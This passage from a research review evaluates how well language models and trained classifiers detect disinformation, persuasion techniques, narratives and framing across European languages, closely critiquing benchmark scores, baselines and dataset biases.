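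Some of it can still be worked out from the share of disinformation in each test set. The table shows the five models' average F1 on the short prompt, with and without inoculation, next to the F1 of a program that flags every text.

| Test set | Share of disinformation | F1 if every text is flagged | Short prompt | With inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID | 21% | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| MALINT | 30% | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
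| EUDisinfo | 33% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| ECTF | 41% | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ISOT | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

On ISOT, a program that flags everything would beat four of the five models with the short prompt, so a model could improve its score there just by flagging more. Gemma 3 27B, whose F1 on ISOT rose from 0.53 to 0.76, must have flagged more of the false articles. With 55% disinformation, an F1 of 0.53 means that it caught at most about half of them, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones. An F1 of 0.76 requires catching more than 60%. The F1 scores don't show whether it also flagged more of the true articles.

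Indiscriminate flagging can't explain the improvement on EUDisinfo. With inoculation, all five models reached an F1 of at least 0.84 there, which requires both precision and recall to be above 0.72. Flagging everything would give a precision of 0.33.

But the models may have learned from the prompt what EUvsDisinfo's staff look for. One of the five aims in the prompt is undermining international organisations, and the researchers' example is an article that portrays NATO as an aggressor. That describes many pro-Kremlin stories well, but it also describes some honest criticism of NATO. EUDisinfo's credible articles, which come from the rebuttals, probably include little such criticism, so wrongly flagging it would hardly affect the score. MALINT's annotators worked with nearly the same descriptions of the five aims, so there, too, the inoculation prompt gives the model the labellers' approach.

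Inoculation may work less well on short texts. On the Covid-19 posts in ECTF, four of the five models did worse after inoculation, and Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.80 to 0.73. A single post rarely contains enough evidence of its author's aims, but the prompt still requires an analysis.

PCoT's verdicts seem to depend heavily on its reports. An appendix gives the correlation of each persuasion strategy with the true label and with the model's verdict (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). With the short prompt, manipulative wording correlated more strongly with the verdict than with the true label in all five models. The difference was largest for Claude 3 Haiku (0.79 against 0.63) and negligible for Llama 3.1 8B. So the models seem to treat manipulative wording as better evidence of disinformation than it is. They may also do this without PCoT, but the paper doesn't give the same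 figures for the ordinary prompts.

Finding persuasion in a text is weak evidence of disinformation, because the models reported at least one strategy in 92% of the disinformation and 72% of the credible texts. Texts in which a model found no persuasion are more of a problem. On these, the average F1 was only 0.39 with PCoT, compared with 0.37 with ordinary prompts. Claude 3 Haiku's F1 fell from 0.30 with ordinary prompts to 0.18 with PCoT, perhaps because it treated the lack of persuasion as a sign that the article was credible.

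The F1 of 0.39 is less poor than it looks, because few of the texts in which the models find no persuasion are disinformation. In 100 texts with the average mix, the models find no persuasion in about 3 of the 35 disinformation texts and about 18 of the 65 credible ones. Flagging all 21 as disinformation would give an F1 of 0.24, somewhat below the models' score. Still, these few false texts are the ones that most need outside evidence, and Modzelewski and colleagues recommend fact-checking for them.

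### The fake expert again

PCoT probably wouldn't correct the mistakes that EU DisinfoTest exposed. It classes appeals to authority as justification, along with appeals to popularity, values and fear. The PCoT paper reports that justification is about as common in credible texts as in disinformation, since honest journalists also quote experts. In four of the five models, it had a negative or negligible correlation with the verdict. A model that reads a made-up warning from the IMF would therefore mark justification as present but have little reason to count it against the article.

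PCoT could worsen the verdicts on emotional but credible texts. The sentence about Zelensky's "unwavering commitment" would probably count as manipulative wording, the strategy that the verdicts already follow too closely. Inoculation would perhaps do less damage, because praise for a president doesn't fit any of the five malicious aims very well. But it would be no better at spotting the false IMF quotation, which has no obvious malicious aim either.

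These are predictions, but they would be cheap to test. Sosnowski and colleagues spent less than $100 running eight models on all 1,344 statements. Researchers could test the predictions by running both methods on the same statements and reporting separately how much disinformation the models catch and how many credible statements they flag.

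## Can models recognise manipulative framing, persuasion techniques and narratives?

Recognising a persuasion technique, a narrative or a frame is different from judging truth, because "this suicidal policy" would be loaded language even if the policy had ruined the town. The evidence is in the text itself, so a language model should not need a search engine. Models still score lower on these tasks than on labelling whole articles as disinformation, probably because there are dozens of possible labels and people disagree about many of them.

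Annotators mark the exact words in which a technique appears, from a single word to several sentences. Two annotators label each document, and a curator then checks and corrects their labels. None of them has to verify facts, because an attack on someone's reputation is defined as a technique whether or not the accusation is true.

### Six strategies and 25 techniques

Much of the European work uses a list of 23 persuasion techniques, grouped into six strategies, from *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023). Organisers of a 2025 competition on Slavic languages added appeal to pity and false equivalence to the list. All the examples below are invented.

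| Strategy | Technique | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Name calling | Pins a label on a person or group | "The fanatics in Brussels" |
| | Guilt by association | Links the target to something hated | "The mayor limits heating, just as the dictatorship did." |
| | Casting doubt | Questions competence | "Can a former dentist run an energy ministry?" |
| | Appeal to hypocrisy | Points to a double standard | "She tells us to save gas and heats her pool." |
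| | Questioning the reputation | Attacks character | "He has never cared about honest people." |
| Justification | Flag waving | Appeals to group pride | "A true Harnfelder buys Harnfeld glass." |
| | Appeal to authority | Leans on a big name | "A Nobel laureate opposes the sanctions, so they must be wrong." |
| | Appeal to popularity | Claims that everyone agrees | "The whole town knows the sanctions have failed." |
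| | Appeal to values | Invokes a shared ideal | "Fairness demands that we reopen the pipeline." |
| | Appeal to fear or prejudice | Frightens the reader | "Without Russian gas, our grandparents will freeze." |
| Simplification | Causal oversimplification | Names one cause where there are several | "The glassworks closed after the sanctions, so the sanctions closed it." |
| | False dilemma | Offers only two choices | "Either we buy Russian gas or Harnfeld dies." |
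| | Consequential oversimplification | Predicts a chain of disasters without proof | "First the glassworks goes, then the school, then the town." |
| | False equivalence | Treats very different things as equal | "A high gas bill is a siege like any other." |
| Distraction | Straw man | Refutes a distorted version of a view | "You want to save gas? So pensioners should sit in the dark." |
| | Red herring | Introduces another subject | "Bills are up, but look at our new stadium." |
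| | Whataboutism | Answers criticism with a counter-accusation | "You dislike our gas deals? What about America's wars?" |
| | Appeal to pity | Replaces evidence with sympathy | "Think of the glassworker's three children." |
| Call | Slogan | Uses a short, striking phrase | "Warm homes first!" |
| | Conversation killer | Shuts down discussion | "That's politicians for you." |
| | Appeal to time | Claims that the moment has come | "Now is the time to reopen the pipeline." |
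| Manipulative wording | Loaded language | Picks emotional words | "This suicidal policy" |
| | Obfuscation | Stays vague on purpose | "Certain circles have their reasons." |
| | Exaggeration or minimisation | Inflates or plays down | "The worst winter Europe has ever known" |
| | Repetition | Says the same thing again and again | "No gas, no glass, no jobs, no future" |

Some persuasion techniques are hard to tell apart. Whataboutism and appeal to hypocrisy both accuse someone of a double standard, but whataboutism uses the accusation to change the subject. Name calling differs from loaded language only in describing a particular person or group.

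The appeal to authority label applies to text that cites real experts as well as bogus ones, provided the text relies on the expert's standing to make its case.

### Which techniques do models find?

SemEval-2023 Task 3 based a public competition on the list. Systems had to identify an article's genre, frames and persuasion techniques in nine languages. The underlying corpus has about 1,700 news articles in six languages. CheckThat!, a series of evaluations on checking claims and news, followed in 2024 with articles in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Portuguese and Slovene. In 2025, the SlavicNLP competition covered parliamentary debates and social media in five Slavic languages, and a Ukrainian competition, UNLP, provided about 9,500 Telegram posts.

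In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) have since published part of the SlavicNLP material, with labels for exact passages and for sentences. The corpus contains 79 Bulgarian and 53 Polish documents from parliamentary debates and 90 Russian documents from Telegram, with 7,412 marked passages. The subjects include the war in Ukraine, abortion law and the euro.

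The researchers asked five models from 2024 and 2025 whether each sentence used a given strategy, without giving them any labelled examples. The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the lowest and highest F1 among the five models.

| Strategy | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | 0.42–0.56 | 0.40–0.44 | 0.26–0.46 |
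| Manipulative wording | 0.46–0.48 | 0.46–0.50 | 0.33–0.41 |
| Simplification | 0.16–0.39 | 0.14–0.28 | 0.18–0.29 |
| Justification | 0.10–0.22 | 0.15–0.38 | 0.00–0.24 |
| Distraction | 0.08–0.28 | 0.10–0.22 | 0.08–0.14 |
| Call | 0.12–0.23 | 0.10–0.27 | 0.11–0.18 |

These scores are low, but they should be compared with those of a program that flags every sentence. Up to a third of the Bulgarian sentences contain an attack on reputation (the exact share depends on how many contain two), so that program could have an F1 of up to 0.50. Four of the five models scored 0.45 or less. Calls occur in under 4% of the Bulgarian sentences, so the program would score about 0.07 on them. The models scored 0.12 to 0.23, which is better than flagging everything but still weak. Attacks on reputation, in the top row of the table, have the best scores partly because they are common.

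Russian scores are slightly lower overall. Language may have little to do with it, since Telegram posts and parliamentary speeches are different kinds of text.

The researchers trained one classifier per language to detect the 25 individual techniques. The Polish classifier reached an F1 of 0.61 on appeals to authority and to values and 0.59 on loaded language, and the Bulgarian one reached 0.68 on name calling. But the macro-F1 over all 25 techniques was only 0.24 in Bulgarian, 0.23 in Polish and 0.07 in Russian. The Russian classifier scored zero on 19 of the 25 techniques, and all three classifiers scored zero on guilt by association, false equivalence and slogans.

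Rarity explains part of this. The whole corpus has only 74 examples of false equivalence, compared with 1,110 of loaded language. But the Bulgarian classifier reached only 0.08 on obfuscation with 102 training sentences, while the Polish one reached 0.61 on appeals to authority with 71. The test sets had 15 and 12 such sentences, so neither score is precise, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

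The annotators struggled with much the same techniques, partly because the label for a single sentence depended on text outside it. To spot a straw man, they had to remember what the opponent had actually said, sometimes many speeches earlier. A red herring looks like an ordinary remark to anyone who has lost track of the original question. With obfuscation, they had to notice that something was missing.

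The results for repetition hint at how much context matters. The researchers also trained a simple program on short letter sequences and gave it only the passages that annotators had already marked. It identified repetition with an F1 of 0.59 in both Bulgarian and Polish, while the much more sophisticated classifiers, working sentence by sentence, scored 0.17 and 0.21. Their task was harder, because they also had to decide whether there was any technique at all. Even so, when a speaker repeats a word in five successive sentences, a classifier that sees only one of them can't detect the repetition.

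Splitting the task into two steps may help. In *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles*, a study of Indian news, Afroz, Vardhan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o Mini identify the broad persuasive intent and then choose the specific technique. They report that it beat trained classifiers this way. The 2026 Slavic study didn't try this, though its two-level list would make it easy.

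### Honest texts persuade too

Good journalism also persuades, so persuasion alone may be a poor sign of disinformation. With PCoT, models found persuasion in 92% of the disinformation but also in 72% of the credible texts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles are disinformation. The models would find persuasion in 92 of those and in 648 of the credible ones. Only 12% of the articles with persuasion would then be disinformation, barely more than the 10% among all articles.

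The models produced the 72% figure, and they may label text as persuasive where a person would not. But human annotators also found persuasion common in the Slavic corpus, marking at least one technique in 50% of the Bulgarian and 46% of the Polish sentences. Parliamentary speeches are openly partisan, so ordinary news reports probably contain fewer techniques, but newspaper opinion pages may contain nearly as many.

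Speakers from any political camp can use these techniques. In the guidelines' Polish examples, a speaker who calls Vladimir Putin "the criminal president" is name calling, and one who describes a free Ukraine and a strong European Union as the foundation of Poland's national interest is flag waving. EUvsDisinfo, which catalogues pro-Kremlin disinformation, would not list either statement.

The objection rules out any detector that treats the use of a persuasion technique as proof of disinformation. It is weaker against a detector that considers which techniques a text uses and how often, because some, such as manipulative wording, are better signs of disinformation than others. It is unclear how well these signs would separate disinformation from angry but honest commentary, since the credible articles in such test sets come largely from reputable newsrooms, whose editors tend to remove loaded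 words from reports.

### Narratives and the roles people play in them

An article can convey a narrative with accurate facts and hardly any loaded words. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether systems could recognise such narratives in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian news about the war in Ukraine and climate change. The test covered both implied and openly stated narratives.

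One annotated article accurately reports that the Munich Philharmonic cut its ties with the conductor Valery Gergiev and that Carnegie Hall cancelled performances by the pianist Denis Matsuev, but it presents these events as a wave of hatred against Russian culture. The annotators gave it the narrative "Russia is the victim" and the sub-narrative "The West is Russophobic". They also gave each named actor a role, such as victim for Russia and bigot for Carnegie Hall.

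The competition had three parts, each with its own measure:

- Systems had to assign one or more of 22 roles to each marked name, such as peacemaker, traitor or scapegoat. A prediction counts only if it matches the annotators' roles exactly. The set has 7,396 names in 1,779 articles.
- Systems had to choose all the sub-narratives that fit an article. They belong to 11 broad narratives about the war and 10 about the climate, plus "other". The score is an F1 for each article, averaged over the articles. If an article has two correct labels and a system gives three, one of them right, its F1 for that article is 0.4. This set has about 2,400 articles.
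- Systems had to explain, in at most 80 words, why an article's main narrative fits. The score measures how similar the explanation is to one that a person wrote.

The table gives the best result in each European language. The baseline is random guessing for roles and narratives, and a small prompted Phi-3 model for explanations.

| Task | Bulgarian | English | Portuguese | Russian | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
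| Roles (exact matches) | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Narratives (F1 per article) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Explanations (similarity) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63–0.68 |

Models trained on labelled articles won nearly all the contests. The team DUTIR won three of the four European role contests by translating the articles into English, training several language models on them and using another model to combine their answers. GateNLP won three of the four narrative contests with a trained Llama 3.2 that chose the broad narrative before the specific one. Prompting came close in English, where the team INSALyon2 placed third with 0.41 against GateNLP's 0.44. INSALyon2 gave each narrative its own language-model agent and let the agents confer, without any training on the labelled articles.

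The explanation scores are a weak measure of whether the explanations are right. Phi-3 scores 0.67 in English without any training and the winner scores 0.75, so it seems that any fluent text on the same subject would earn a large part of the score.

Disagreement among annotators limits what a system can achieve on narratives. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.46 for the specific narratives, below the 0.67 that researchers usually want. The organisers note that agreement was lower on comparable tasks, such as the 2023 persuasion corpus. Disagreement can't be the only obstacle, because the Bulgarian annotators agreed far more than the Russian ones (0.64 against 0.42), yet the best Bulgarian system scored lower than the best Russian one.

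The way the organisers chose the articles probably inflates the systems' scores. They ranked candidate articles partly by how well the text matched phrases such as "Climate hoax" and partly by the score of a classifier trained to detect persuasion techniques, then reviewed the top candidates by hand. Articles that push a narrative in mild, unusual language would tend to rank low and be left out. The organisers also acknowledge that the narratives are ones that interest media analysts at Western institutions.

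An article can contain several narratives, and a label for the whole text doesn't show where they are. *PolyNarrative* (Nikolaidis et al., 2025) labels individual paragraphs of Bulgarian, English, Portuguese and Russian news on the same two subjects. Paragraph labels let a person check a system's answer much faster.

### Framing across languages

Three reporters could describe the closure of the Harnfeld glassworks accurately and still leave readers with different impressions. One might write about lost revenue, another about the poorest families paying the most for heat, and a third about the officials who failed to plan. Communication scholars would call these economic, fairness and political frames, and they commonly use a list of 14 frames plus "other".

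Sinelnik and Hovy looked for these frames in their EUvsDisinfo articles in Russian, French, Spanish and Italian, comparing two methods that predate prompting. The first translates English lists of words typical of each frame, expands them with related words in the target language, and counts how often the words appear. The second uses XLM-R, trained on labelled English news, to classify English translations of the articles. Both methods rely on a collection of about 45,000 articles on six policy issues, and the collection's frames reflect American politics.

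The methods picked the same main frame for only 10% of the French articles and 19% of the Russian ones. Two programs picking at random from 14 equally likely frames would agree on 7%. XLM-R had a macro-F1 of 0.65 on the English news it was trained on, but only about a third on a sample of hand-labelled sentences from the target corpus.

To get around this, Sinelnik and Hovy counted a frame only where both methods found it, and left out the frames on which the methods did worst. Russian articles then stood out for health and safety, French ones for morality, Italian ones for relations between countries, and Spanish ones for cultural identity. From these differences they conclude that the framing follows the readers' language. The differences may well be real, but the methods are weak enough that the word lists or the translations could also have produced them. The study also doesn't compare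 the articles with ordinary news. French reporting in general may moralise more than Italian reporting, so the differences could reflect each country's usual reporting rather than the campaign's choices.

Newer models might do better, but results from a related American test aren't encouraging. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to label 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right, with equal numbers of each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 48% correct and a macro-F1 of 0.46, compared with 33% correct for guessing. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro came close behind. The commercial models all overused "centre". Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious, but they didn't test this. The test shows only that recent models miss much of the slant recorded in the reference labels, since political slant isn't the same as the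 14 frames and three labels are a crude way to describe an article.

### Finding narratives that nobody has listed

A fixed list can't include a storyline that somebody invents next month. Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026), in *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, tried to let the narratives emerge from the data. They collected 1.26 million posts from X, Reddit and Telegram, 80% of them in German. The X posts, about two thirds of the total, date from the two months before Germany's federal election in February 2025. Their method has four steps:

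1. Qwen3.5-122B, an open reasoning model, reads each post and decides whether it contains part of a manipulative narrative. The prompt describes known influence operations, such as Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that clones the websites of real newspapers. It also instructs the model to pass over ordinary criticism of the government and complaints about money.
2. Another model turns each remaining post into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that posts with a similar manipulative purpose get similar numbers.
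3. One algorithm compresses the 4,096 numbers to five, and another looks for dense groups of at least 400 posts. It discards posts that fit no group.
4. A larger Qwen model reads each group and writes a one-sentence description of its narrative.

The result was 41 groups. The largest contains 15,379 posts accusing the government of deliberately endangering German children by letting in violent migrants. Posts in the next accuse it of sacrificing peace to a proxy war against Russia. The number of groups depends partly on the settings, since a minimum group size of 100 gave 118 groups and one of 1,000 gave 24.

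To check the filter, one person labelled 200 posts, half of which the model had flagged, without seeing the model's answers. The person agreed with 66 of the 100 flags and found six narratives among the 100 unflagged posts, which gives a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.92. Posts that the person found too ambiguous were replaced with clearer ones, so the scores leave out the hardest cases.

The recall of 0.92 also depends on flagged posts making up half the sample. Schneider and colleagues mention that the filter keeps roughly 10% of posts. At that rate, about 126,000 flagged posts would contain some 83,000 narratives, and the other 1.13 million posts, at six in a hundred, would contain another 68,000, so the filter would catch about 55% of the narratives. The rate of six in a hundred is based on only six posts, too few for a firm estimate, but the filter probably misses far more narratives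 than the 0.92 suggests.

One of the false alarms was a post whose author said they would vote only for a party that put "remigration", a slogan for the mass removal of migrants, in its programme. The model classified the post as part of a campaign, while the human rater saw a private citizen with a radical opinion. It is impossible to tell from a single post which was right, because coordination is visible only across many accounts.

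Schneider and colleagues expect the grouping step to remove such mistakes, since a stray post won't have 400 others like it. This would work for random errors, but thousands of people may repeat a popular slogan independently, and their posts would form the kind of dense group that the algorithm keeps.

The person also read the model's reasons and accepted them for 95.5% of the 200 posts, although the two had disagreed on the labels of 40. The person therefore accepted the model's reasons for at least 31 of the posts they had labelled differently, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that the label is right.

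The group descriptions should be read with the same caution. The last prompt defines a narrative as a malicious plot and requires the model to identify an enemy and a manipulative angle, so the model would probably name both even for a group of sincere complaints. Schneider and colleagues report no human check of the 41 descriptions. One person could check them in a few days by reading 50 random posts from each group.

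## Do the detectors work equally well in every European language?

The same detector's score can differ by 0.2 or more between two languages, but the test sets cause much of the difference. They cover different stories, contain different shares of disinformation and, for many languages, have only a few dozen articles. The classifier test that Leite and colleagues ran on their EUvsDisinfo articles includes only 11 of the EU's 24 official languages.

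### A classifier that only recognises the language

Because EUvsDisinfo's rebuttals mostly cite English sources, only 6% of the English articles in the dataset are disinformation, compared with 92% of the Russian and 94% of the Georgian ones. A classifier trained on all the languages together can therefore learn to predict whether an article is disinformation from its language rather than its content.

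Imagine a program that can't read but can tell Russian from English. It labels every Russian article "disinformation" and every English article "credible". On the English and Russian articles in the test, it would do roughly this:

| | Labelled disinformation (all Russian articles) | Labelled credible (all English articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 5,359 | 393 |
| Credible | 466 | 6,153 |

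The program would label 93% of the articles correctly and have a macro-F1 of 0.93, even though it ignores what they say. If the two languages are scored separately, its macro-F1 falls to 0.48 in each, because it gives every article in a language the same label. This is why Leite and colleagues calculated a score for each language before averaging.

Their classifier mBERT scored 0.89 in English and 0.83 in Russian, so it had learned more than to tell the languages apart. It was right on 95% of Russian articles overall, but if it made as many false alarms as misses, a macro-F1 of 0.83 means that it wrongly flagged about three in ten of the credible ones. If all its errors were false alarms, the kind of error that treating Russian as a sign of disinformation would produce, it flagged nearly half of them. Such errors would harm independent journalists who write in Russian.

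A prompted model hasn't learned the dataset's mix of labels, but it may still respond differently to different languages. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested how open models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian respond to Russian disinformation. In Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to it, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. The study examined the models' own answers rather than their labels for articles, but the results suggest that a model's apparent national orientation may be a poor basis for choosing a detector.

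### What thirty Finnish articles can show

This table gives the macro-F1 of the two best classifiers in each language. Leite and colleagues divided the articles into ten parts, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation across those parts. The third column, calculated from the published shares, gives the number of articles in each language's rarer class.

| Language | Articles | In the rarer class | Disinformation | mBERT | XLM-R |
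|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6,546 | 393 | 6% | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.03 |
| Russian | 5,825 | 466 | 92% | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.82 ± 0.03 |
| German | 313 | 97 | 69% | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| French | 292 | 126 | 57% | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.10 |
| Spanish | 287 | 43 | 85% | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 0.85 ± 0.12 |
| Georgian | 156 | 9 | 94% | 0.73 ± 0.22 | 0.66 ± 0.22 |
| Czech | 152 | 41 | 73% | 0.83 ± 0.12 | 0.88 ± 0.10 |
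| Polish | 147 | 44 | 30% | 0.88 ± 0.08 | 0.82 ± 0.12 |
| Italian | 103 | 18 | 83% | 0.81 ± 0.15 | 0.78 ± 0.15 |
| Lithuanian | 78 | 28 | 36% | 0.89 ± 0.15 | 0.78 ± 0.18 |
| Romanian | 68 | 17 | 25% | 0.73 ± 0.25 | 0.88 ± 0.16 |
| Slovak | 35 | 3 | 91% | 0.86 ± 0.25 | 0.92 ± 0.19 |
| Serbian | 31 | 4 | 87% | 0.82 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.29 |
| Finnish | 30 | 8 | 27% | 0.66 ± 0.30 | 0.77 ± 0.31 |

In the seven languages with at least 40 articles in the rarer class, mBERT scores between 0.83 and 0.92. This range is fairly narrow and gives no sign that the classifier fails in Czech or Polish.

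The scores for the smallest languages mean very little. Each part contains about three Finnish articles. If two are credible and one is disinformation, a model that classifies all three correctly has a macro-F1 of 1, and a model that labels all three credible has 0.40. With a spread of 0.30 between parts, the average over ten parts is uncertain by roughly 0.2 either way, so mBERT's true Finnish score could be below 0.5 or above 0.8.

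The Slovak scores are much higher but no more reliable. The set has only about three credible Slovak articles, so at least seven of the ten parts contain none. On such a part, common scoring software gives a macro-F1 of 1 to a program that labels everything "disinformation". That program would average about 0.82 in Slovak and 0.76 in Serbian. Naive Bayes, the weakest of the four baselines, scored 0.83 and 0.76, so it had probably learned only which label was more common.

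This also affects the 0.44 average that an earlier section gave for a program that ignores the text. That figure was calculated with each language's articles as a single set. The program scores higher when the scores are averaged over small parts of each set, so the classifiers' lead over it is smaller than it looked.

A test on thirty articles can show that a detector fails completely, but it is too small to rank two detectors that work. If a detector gets 25 of 30 right, its true accuracy is probably between 66% and 93%. It would take more than 200 articles to narrow that range to five percentage points either way.

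### Prompted models in six languages

Modzelewski and colleagues tested whether having models analyse malicious intent before giving a verdict also helps outside English, using larger samples of about 500 EUvsDisinfo texts per language. The scores are F1 for disinformation, averaged over the same three prompts and five models (from 2024 and 2025) as in their English tests.

| Language | Ordinary prompts | With intent analysis |
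|---|---|---|
| German | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Estonian | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Polish | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| French | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The method raised the average in all six languages. It helped most where a model scored poorly without it. In Polish, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.56 to 0.87 with the short prompt, whereas Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.860 to 0.855 with the longest prompt.

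The average gain of 0.14 is more than twice the 0.06 that the team measured on its five English sets, but most of the difference seems to come from the kind of material rather than the language. The prompt describes aims that pro-Kremlin stories often serve, and the gain was about 0.10 on EUDisinfo, the one English set that also comes from the EUvsDisinfo database.

The method also didn't narrow the gap between languages. German scored 0.18 higher than the weakest language both before and after. The cause is hard to identify because the team reports the share of disinformation only for the six languages combined (49%). If each language had the same share, a program that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.66, higher than the ordinary prompts achieved in French or Russian.

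### Why Russian scores highest in SWARM

Russian ranked near the bottom in that test, but it ranks first in SWARM, a collection of search results that Tonneau and colleagues labelled by whether they support Russian propaganda narratives. The table covers SWARM's seven European languages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supporting pages that a model catches and the share of other pages that it correctly leaves unflagged. Guessing gives 0.5 whatever the mix of pages.

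| Language | Pages that support a narrative | Best trained classifier, F1 | GPT-5.4, F1 | GPT-5.4, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 36% | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Ukrainian | 15% | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| English | 20% | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| German | 21% | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Polish | 10% | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 14% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Portuguese | 17% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

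GPT-5.4 has a much higher F1 in Russian than in Polish, but its balanced accuracy is almost the same in both. The F1 scores differ because supporting pages make up a larger share of the Russian pages than of the Polish ones. A detector that caught 76% of supporting pages and wrongly flagged 8% of the others in every language would have an F1 of 0.80 on the Russian pages and 0.61 on the Polish ones.

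GPT-5.4 has the best F1 in five of the nine languages, but the much smaller GPT-5-nano is best in German (0.76) and Arabic, Qwen2.5-72B in Portuguese (0.69), and Qwen2.5-7B in Hindi. Even with hindsight, choosing the best model for each language would give an average of 0.74, barely above the 0.73 that GPT-5.4 scores when it reads every page in its original language. Some of these wins may also be due to luck, since Portuguese has only about 40 supporting pages and Hindi 17.

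The best balanced accuracy that any method reached is lower in English (0.83) than in Polish (0.87) or Russian (0.86). Tonneau and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier findings that language models are strongest in English. Label quality may be part of the reason, because the coders agreed least in English (an alpha of 0.41, against 0.62 in Russian). These two alphas come from only 52 and 70 documents, so the gap between them is uncertain.

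### Train, translate or prompt?

Developers who need a detector for many languages have three main options. They can train one classifier on labelled texts in all the languages, translate everything into English first, or prompt a large model with the original text.

Gouliev, Wang and Waters (2025) ran the largest European test of joint training in *PolyTruth*. They took 30,243 statements in more than 25 languages that European fact-checkers had debunked between 2009 and 2024, and paired each with a true statement on the same subject. They then trained five multilingual models, all far smaller than a modern chatbot, on 80% of the statements and tested them on another 10%. They compared results in five languages with many training examples (English, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish) and four with fewer (Bulgarian, Greek, Hungarian and Slovak).

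| Model | Accuracy, all languages | F1, well-resourced languages | F1, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RemBERT | 87.1% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| XLM-R | 85.4% | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| mT5 | 84.6% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| XLM | 81.0% | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| mBERT | 79.3% | 0.83 | 0.61 |

Every model did worse in the languages with less data, and the weaker models' scores dropped the most. mBERT did about as well as XLM-R on the articles in Leite and colleagues' dataset, but here it did clearly worse, especially in the smaller languages. Gouliev and colleagues attribute this mainly to XLM-R's much larger and more varied training text.

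All of these scores are probably too high. Fact-checkers collected the false statements, but OpenAI's API generated most of the true ones, so a classifier could learn to recognise the style of machine-generated text. The true statements also tend to read like rebuttals. In five of the six published example pairs, the true statement contains an explicit denial, such as a Romanian one saying that no bill for the alleged tax exists. A classifier that looked for denials would do well on this test but badly on news, where honest reports rarely deny anything.

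A jointly trained model has a harder task when it is tested on a language that wasn't in its training data. In *When Scale Meets Diversity*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues trained XLM-R on fact-checked claims and evidence in 13 languages from around the world, with seven labels from "true" to "false". Its macro-F1 was 0.58 on new claims in those languages and 0.43 on claims in 12 languages it hadn't been trained on. mT5's fell from 0.48 to 0.19. Part of the drop may come from differences between fact-checking sites, since claims in other languages also come from other sites with their own practices.

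Prompted models from 2024 with 7 to 12 billion parameters scored only slightly lower in the unseen languages, but only because their scores were already low in the others. Given the evidence and an example of each label, they scored between 0.11 and 0.15 in both groups of languages.

Translation makes little difference to the strongest models. In SWARM, switching between the original texts and their English translations changed F1 by at most 0.02. The two open Qwen models did slightly better with the translations and GPT-5.4 with the originals. The comparison is a little unfair to the originals because the coders read the translations, so their labels miss any support for a narrative that was lost in translation. These losses seem to have been small. Native or fluent speakers rated 78 translations and found that 67 were adequate, 11 lost some nuance and none distorted the meaning. Translations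 from German and Polish had the most problems, with four of ten from German and three of ten from Polish rated imperfect.

A team with access to a strong model can therefore skip both training and translation for these nine languages. SWARM doesn't include any of the EU's smaller languages, such as Estonian, Latvian or Maltese, in which models have seen far less text.

### Finding earlier fact-checks in other languages

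Translation made a bigger difference in a related task, checking whether any fact-checker has already reviewed a claim. Finding earlier reviews could save fact-checkers in small countries a lot of work, because a false story often reaches them after someone has debunked it in another language.

*Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024 in 20 languages, 14 of them European. A search program first found the fact-checked claims most similar to a social media post. The language model then classified each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the post. Six annotators had labelled 16,000 pairs of posts and claims, 16% of them as relevant.

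With ten worked examples in its prompt, the best model, Mistral Large, reached a macro-F1 of 0.82 when the post and the fact-check were in the same language and 0.81 when they were in different languages. It discarded 91% of the irrelevant fact-checks but also 19% of the relevant ones, so a fact-checker who relied on it would redo some work.

The models generally did best in languages with a lot of training text, such as English, and worse in Czech, Hungarian, Polish and Slovak. Translating the posts and fact-checks into English helped most models, as these averages over the different prompts show.

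| Models | Original, same language | Translated, same language | Original, two languages | Translated, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with 70 billion parameters or more | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
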